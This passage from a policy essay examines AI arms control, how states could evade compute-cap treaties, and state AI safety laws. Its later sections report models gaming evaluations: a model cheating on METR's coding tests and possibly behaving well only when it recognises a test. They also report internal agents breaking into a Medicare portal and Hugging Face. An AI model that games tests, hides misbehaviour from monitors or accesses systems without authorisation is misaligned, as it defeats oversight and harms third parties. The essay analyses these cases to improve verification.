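Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre are more hopeful in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses. Such a limit is more likely to succeed if the weapon has modest military value and seems especially cruel or destabilising. States also need a clear rule that they can obey and verify, and the fewer countries that must agree, the better.

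Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating things that other countries can observe. If governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, they could ban all armed small drones instead of trying to identify the ones with forbidden software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not just those with nuclear warheads. A broader ban is easier to verify, but armies would have to give up more, in this case even armed small drones that a human pilots throughout.

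States could also regulate how autonomous systems behave. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on crewless ships and other autonomous vessels, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. If a crewless ship came too close to another navy's vessel, that vessel's crew would see it, and neither side would need to inspect the other's software. The researchers who proposed the dead-zone theory also favour rules on behaviour, though they note that other states can respond only after the damage is done. Such rules would not help with AI in nuclear command, where a rival would have nothing to observe.

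Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on its success, and that states mostly comply because they fear others will retaliate in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This makes non-binding agreements more promising, but fear of retaliation is a weaker deterrent when breaches are hidden, because a state cannot respond to a breach it does not detect. A state that wrongly suspects a breach may also abandon its own restraint.

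Accidents can also end mutual restraint. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided attacking each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could set off a similar exchange, especially if its owner could not prove that the attack was a mistake.

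### What governments agreed in November 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached an understanding about human control of military AI. It involves only two countries, which is an advantage by Lamberth and Scharre's criteria, but the rule is far from clear. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television the next day, using "SI" (superintelligence) to mean AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

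Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that the US administration has not explained whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could just approve a whole operation. If approving the operation were enough, the commander could leave AI to choose every target within it.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no reference to the understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

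TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the US nor China has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance. The understanding may still be useful if it leads officials to discuss what human control requires. For now, either government could let AI select targets during an operation and claim to be keeping its word, and the other would have no agreed text to cite in response.

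Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a much larger group of countries finished a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which already bans blinding lasers. Before the talks, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Decisions require consensus, so any one country could block the proposal, and it failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments.

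The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported at the UN General Assembly the month before.

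If Lamberth and Scharre are right about legal status, what the experts choose to prohibit and how others could check compliance may matter more than whether the result is binding. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging but limited precedent. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people but sets no technical limits, and Lamberth and Scharre judged it successful in 2023. But autonomy is useful in many more weapons, so armies have more to gain from breaking a rule against it.

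The convention's members may find it difficult to discuss compliance checks. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out existing rules.

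## How the development of powerful AI could escape detection

An agreement on powerful AI could cap large training runs or, like the hypothetical one Daley described in War on the Rocks, require parties to declare them in advance. Training runs are easier to observe than the software in a drone, but a party could still evade such an agreement by hiding a computing cluster, spreading a run over many sites, using uncounted chips, or waiting for more efficient algorithms.

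### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and chips run well below their peak in real training. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The cluster draws about 40 MW if each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kW per H100, which would bring the total to 29 MW.

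The violator could also use fewer chips for longer. About 7,900 chips could finish the run in a year on 11 MW, but monitors would have a year to find them. If monitors had a 10% chance each month of discovering the larger cluster, they would have a 29% chance of finding it before its run ended. The smaller cluster would be safer for the violator only if monitors had less than about a 3% chance of finding it each month.

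There is no agreed limit on how much compute an AI training run may use. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run that just reached the lowest cap would need about 290 chips and 0.4 MW of power. A lower cap prohibits more training runs, but monitors then have to find much smaller clusters.

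### Undeclared clusters

A computing cluster turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is often the best clue to its presence in overhead images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this clue is weaker at smaller sites.

| Number of H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Far more cooling than a building of about 2,000 m² normally has |
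| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | The same equipment as on a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

A data-centre classifier by Joshua Clymer identified every site in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a detection threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program built on open research. Still, a satellite search would probably notice an undisguised 40 MW cluster but could easily miss a 4 MW one.

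Inspectors could also search electricity records for training clusters, which draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories use power just as steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a cluster would be unlikely to arrange. Such a government could avoid the grid by building its own power station, although the station might attract attention.

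Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000 chips in the example. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied what a determined state could hide. A state could try putting the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images could expose such a site, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

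Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre that a government makes no attempt to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This suggests that outsiders could check the data centres a government declares, but it is weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner has disguised it.

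The people who build and operate a cluster could also reveal it. Suppose 200 people know about a secret run, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it before it ends. The chance that at least one reports it is 18%. With 2,000 people it would be 86%, and with 50 only 5%, so a violator could gain a lot by using AI to keep the group small. These figures are only a guide, because real employees influence one another, and a state can choose loyal ones and threaten the rest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively easy to set up but, for the same reason, uncertain in their effect.

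### Runs spread over many sites

A violator could split the example run equally across ten sites, each using about 2,900 chips and 4 MW. If all ten were secret, monitors would still have to find them, and each would be a smaller target than a single site. The violator could instead rent chips in ten openly declared data centres, perhaps in several countries. Each data centre would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the limit, so no operator would see a run large enough to declare.

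To discover this breach, investigators would have to combine the operators' rental contracts and payment records and look for unusually heavy traffic between the sites. But the contracts might name ten apparently unrelated shell companies, and investigators would then have to establish who controlled them. A government could also claim that a private company had acted without its knowledge. Baker and colleagues therefore treat accounting for the use of known data centres as a separate task from finding hidden ones.

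Slow connections between sites also make training harder for the violator. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different batches of data and then combine the results, called gradients, to update the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, one set of gradients takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it would take more than four minutes over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, and nearly two hours over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. Chips inside a data centre exchange gradients within seconds. Developers can compress the gradients or send them less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computation.

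A violator could also, in principle, disperse training much more widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement under which owners must register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether a violator could evade this rule by connecting thousands of clusters small enough to go unregistered, called nodes, over the internet. The agreement would forbid this, but an owner whose node was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger network. The paper's example training run would need at least 1,800 nodes of 16 H100s each, even if the slow connections between them wasted none of their work.

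The researcher built a simulator from published experiments and used it to predict how well such training would work at larger scales. As a result, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so a limit on speed alone would have let an evader put many more of them in one node. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many nodes.

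A node's memory limits the size of the model it can train, because it has to hold the model as well as the data it is processing. One common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a node with 1,280 gigabytes could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. A violator would have to divide a 400-billion-parameter model among at least five nodes, which would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly over slow connections.

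MIRI expects that a network of this kind would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it very unlikely to stay secret. That prediction is plausible for thousands of tiny sites, although it extrapolates beyond any run researchers have attempted. The argument is less reassuring for ten larger sites with fast private connections, which would need far fewer people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so an agreement may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

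### Diverted chips

A violator would need chips wherever it hid its data centres. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could count new chips as they left the factory.

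Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example, 29,000 of them would be less than 3% of the missing million.

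New production will also challenge any tracking system, because even a small share of it is a lot of computing power. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips provide it. Losing track of only 1.5% of that quarter's shipments would leave enough computing power unaccounted for to carry out the example run.

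### What chip smuggling shows

The best evidence on how well governments can track chips comes from US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. Published estimates of how many differ widely.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China...* (2025), an announcement by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Part of their evidence was 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips on online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

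A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts all smuggling through 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of that range, so most of the uncertainty concerns smuggling that nobody has found. The median would be enough for more than twenty runs like the example at once, if one owner could gather the chips.

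The chip smuggling that investigators have uncovered left ordinary commercial traces. In a 2025 case, the Department of Justice described how a defendant named Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the chips were and who would receive them. But the sellers still had to be paid, and more than $50 million in payments to Hsu and his company, Hao Global, originated in China.

A second case shows that a violator can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with a scheme to divert what the Department of Justice called "massive quantities of servers" to customers in China. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another Washington think tank, the three allegedly sent servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and put dummy servers with false serial numbers in American warehouses before customs inspections. If this is true, an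 inspector who only counted servers would have found nothing wrong. In March 2026 two of the accused were awaiting trial and the third was a fugitive.

Researchers have also found evidence of smuggling in customs data, without access to the smugglers' records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap justifies investigating the trade route but does not identify any shipment or smuggler.

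Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to China and Hong Kong. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, which is less than half of one percent of the Malaysian trade gap alone. In Chinese procurement records, it also found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutions had bought through little-known suppliers. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its totals are almost certainly too low.

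Nvidia has dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted its AI chips. Its denial is hard to believe given the indictments and the number of independent sources, and it doesn't help establish which estimate is closest.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in a data centre in another country instead of smuggling them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that US controls generally covered the sale and shipment of chips but not this remote use.

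The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is responsible for export controls, has tried to close the gap with a new rule. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule applies in the same way to several other countries under US arms embargoes.

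A chip's score in this unit is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 15,840. The limit therefore equals about 758 H100s, which would draw roughly 1 MW. At the speed in the example, they could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

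The rule also limits the combined capacity of linked data centres that share workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can extend to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. But a company could rent 750 H100s from each of 39 separate providers and connect them itself. The sites would arguably then be linked, but each provider might see only a small customer. Someone would again have to compare the providers' records to find the breach.

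A new BIS rule makes it harder for suppliers to claim they didn't know about a forbidden use. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of such a use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. The rule is too new to judge by its results, and a customer that seems cooperative can still give a supplier false information.

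Violators have not always been penalised when caught. FDD (2026) criticised earlier government guidance for letting companies that had bought controlled chips without a licence keep operating them until further notice. Similar leniency under an agreement on training runs would let a violator keep the chips it could use to break the agreement again.

### What export controls cannot show

China never agreed to US export controls on chips. Under a treaty, both countries would have promised to declare their chips and, probably, to admit inspectors. Inspectors could compare factory records with the declarations and ask to see any chips that had not been declared. They should therefore find diverted chips more easily than US investigators do now, so today's smuggling figures may overstate how many chips a treaty partner could divert undetected.

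Known chip-smuggling schemes could understate how well a government could hide a treaty violation. Smugglers work for profit, so they have to find customers, sometimes by advertising online. A government breaking a treaty could use its intelligence services, alter its own customs records and keep the chips for one secret project. It would leave fewer of the commercial traces that exposed the known schemes.

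Those schemes are also a biased sample, because the most successful smugglers are not indicted. Estimates like Epoch AI's are meant to correct for this, but they depend on assumptions about how much smuggling investigators have missed. Nobody can tell from the record what share of diverted chips a treaty's monitors would find.

Large-scale diversion of AI chips has already happened, and chips smuggled today may still be working when a future agreement begins. If their owners do not declare them, monitors would start with an incomplete inventory, even if they counted every new chip.

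### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, a party can train an equally capable model without reaching the limit, even if monitors have counted every chip. The table shows how the 10²⁶ FLOP run would change if the chips stayed the same and algorithmic efficiency improved at illustrative rates of threefold or sixfold a year.

| Years from now | Compute needed at 3× a year | Chips and power | Compute needed at 6× a year | Chips and power |
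|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000; 40 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000; 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600; 14 MW | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800; 7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200; 4.5 MW | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800; 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100; 1.5 MW | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130; 0.2 MW |

If the parties lowered the limit to keep up, the rule would be effective again, but violations would be harder to detect. The power needed to do the run at a single site would fall below 10 MW after about 15 months at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed.

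Lower limits would also affect a larger number of honest users. An agreement that at first covered only a few AI companies might after three years also cover universities and ordinary businesses, whose records someone would have to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters will become unworkable before the other parts of an agreement do, because inspectors can monitor a known chip however low the limit falls.

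An efficient algorithm leaves little physical trace. Outsiders might learn of it from a published paper, a researcher who changes jobs, or a model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. A government could keep the paper secret and the model out of public use. Some proposals would therefore restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including several aimed at secret projects. But a research team needs far less equipment than a large training run, so monitors would have less to look for.

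### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement in which the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

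About 300,000 chips would be 1.5% of today's 20.2 million, enough for ten runs like the example at once. A government could therefore break a 10²⁶ FLOP limit many times over and still be far from dominance, because its rivals could use nearly all the other chips. If the forecast is right, the gain from a breach, *g* in the earlier model, would be much smaller than a leader hoping for a lasting lead might expect.

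The forecast is a judgement about a situation that has never occurred, and it depends on how many chips a state could divert before the agreement began. It concerns how long the project would take to succeed, not how soon monitors would discover it.

Better algorithms could shorten the decade by making each hidden chip more useful. The Astral Codex Ten post accepts that progress in chips and algorithms will eventually make such an agreement unworkable. Once the computers in a university laboratory can train a dangerous model, a state could hide the computers it needs in a few ordinary buildings.

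## Why safety tests and incident reports can give a false picture

Some rules let a company build a powerful model but require the company to look for dangers and tell the authorities what it finds. The authorities then judge compliance mainly from tests of the model and the company's own reports, both of which can mislead them even if nobody has hidden any chips.

### What AI companies have to do

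The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same amount as the example run in the previous section. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models it uses internally.

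The company writes the framework itself, so it can make weak commitments and still meet them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the expertise. California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and then checks their claims. But the report also says the state must strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

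New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws.

| State | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Now | 15 days after the company discovers it | Not required |
| New York | From January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that it happened | Not required |
| Illinois | From January 2027 | 72 hours after the company has grounds for a reasonable belief that it happened | Every year from January 2028 |

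New York's 72-hour deadline is taken from the governor's memo on the law, which is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that lawmakers amended the law in March 2026. The final version kept the deadline but dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

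Illinois is the first state to require AI safety audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies have until 2028 to prepare. Under the bill the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may read unredacted documents, but the company can insist that this happens on its premises and can restrict note-taking, much as a state does under managed access. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The company must publish a summary within 30 days.

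The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. The audit also measures the company largely against a framework the company wrote. Still, the audit should make a false report riskier, because someone outside the company will have read the documents behind the report.

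The federal government has relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports. The signatories also said they would work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Standard, 2026).

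The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two auditors could test the same model in different ways and reach opposite conclusions while both satisfying the accord.

### When a model recognises a test

A test result is useful to a regulator only as a guide to how the model will behave in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the result misleading if it leads the model to behave differently than it otherwise would.

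Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. The laboratory readings were accurate, but regulators could learn almost nothing from them about emissions in normal driving. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven, and US regulators announced the violation in 2015.

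Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had approved it. An AI model could end up doing the same without anyone intending it. Developers reward good behaviour and correct bad behaviour when they see it. If they see it mostly in tests, the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble tests. The company might then send regulators a reassuring report that it sincerely believes. California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not those a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

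A model that can recognise tests may look safer than one that breaks its rules less often. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of ordinary tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the rules in those, but behaves as usual in the rest. Testers will see it break the rules only 1% of the time. A second model that breaks them 2% of the time everywhere will look twice as bad, although it breaks them only a fifth as often in ordinary tasks.

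More testing doesn't necessarily help. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *f* that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 1,000 tests, *f* is about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 provide evidence about ordinary use, and *f* rises to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, a perfect score would be compatible with any failure rate. The testers couldn't distinguish these cases unless they had some way to tell which tests the model had recognised.

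### A result that depended on the scoring

Tests can also fail because a model cheats. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

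GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
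| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. METR usually uses the first method, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

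A model could exploit a flaw in a test without understanding that it was being tested, so cheating does not prove evaluation awareness. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, but its report does not include how often this changed the model's behavior. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a capability test can produce an ambiguous score, but weaker evidence that models behave better when they know someone is checking.

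METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported a good deal of it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but a regulator could not use it alone, because both good and bad test results could then count against a company. The regulator needs evidence from outside the test to determine whether a model is safer or just better at hiding its misbehaviour.

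The contract behind the evaluation was also a weakness, because it gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request and that the two had informally agreed OpenAI would review only for confidentiality. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The Medicare case

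Incident reports could provide some of that outside evidence, since they describe what a model did rather than how it scored. However, their reliability depends on how well the company searches for incidents.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

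The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it only through a review of its models' past activity, which it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents tabled in the Australian parliament into a timeline, which shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September.

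The agency heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in the Australian government. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government had missed the intrusion.

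On the public facts, OpenAI probably had no duty under an AI law to report the incident sooner. California's law was in force, but it covers only four kinds of critical safety incident: death or bodily injury from tampering with a model's weights, death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent got past Medicare's restrictions, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI in that way. California decided that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

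If the Medicare breach had qualified, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 27 August. OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian government. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Illinois bill defines a critical safety incident as California's law does, so its shorter deadline would not have applied either. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, but the government plans to introduce one in 2027.

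The deadlines would still be a problem under a broader definition, because all three depend on what the company has found. A company that rarely searches its records will find few incidents to report. If two companies each had 20 incidents, and one found 80% of them while the other found 10%, the first would report 16 and the second 2. A regulator who only counted reports would wrongly trust the second company more.

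OpenAI has since asked California to add a legal requirement that companies monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would be an improvement, although a company might still argue that aggregate statistics and file names are not confidential enough to count.

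### Letting outsiders see more

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to an Indian Express interview with Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology. The evaluators would have the same access as employees while a company was developing a model, and could check whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the legislators behind the three state laws have separately urged the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties would verify.

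Giving evaluators access during training would address evaluation awareness better than another round of tests at the end. They could compare successive versions of a model to see whether a bad behavior disappeared everywhere or only in tests. They could also watch the model do the company's everyday work, which is the nearest equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot confirm that models are not simply learning to escape monitoring, because this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

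An embedded evaluator would learn valuable trade secrets, however, and could come to sympathise with colleagues after months in the same office. Evaluators would also need a firmer right to publish than METR had. The arrangement would be even harder between rival states, because the United States and China would each have to admit the other's evaluators to its leading laboratories, or find a third party that both trusted with access.

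Researchers could also try to learn what a model has recognised by reading its reasoning instead of relying on its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and METR was able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had deliberately not trained the model on whether that reasoning looked acceptable, because doing so could encourage it to hide its intentions. A regulator could require other companies to avoid such training too, but a model's written reasoning may still leave out something that affected its answer.

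A more direct method would be to find the pattern of internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it did, its earlier good behaviour would deserve less trust, but no change could mean that the researchers had suppressed the wrong pattern. Fujimoto and Benz's doubts about such methods apply here too, so this one can't yet settle a dispute over compliance.

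Audits of records are more practical now. An auditor can compare a company's public statements with its test results, including those it left out, and with its internal list of incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to this kind of verification. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors in Illinois must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which should make it harder for a company to hire an auditor who does only a superficial review.

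Even if an auditor confirms that a company reported its tests honestly, the model may have behaved dishonestly in them. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, so an annual audit could examine only a tiny sample by hand. Auditors would probably need AI to search the rest, and would then have to establish that that AI was reliable too.

### Guidance and binding duties in China

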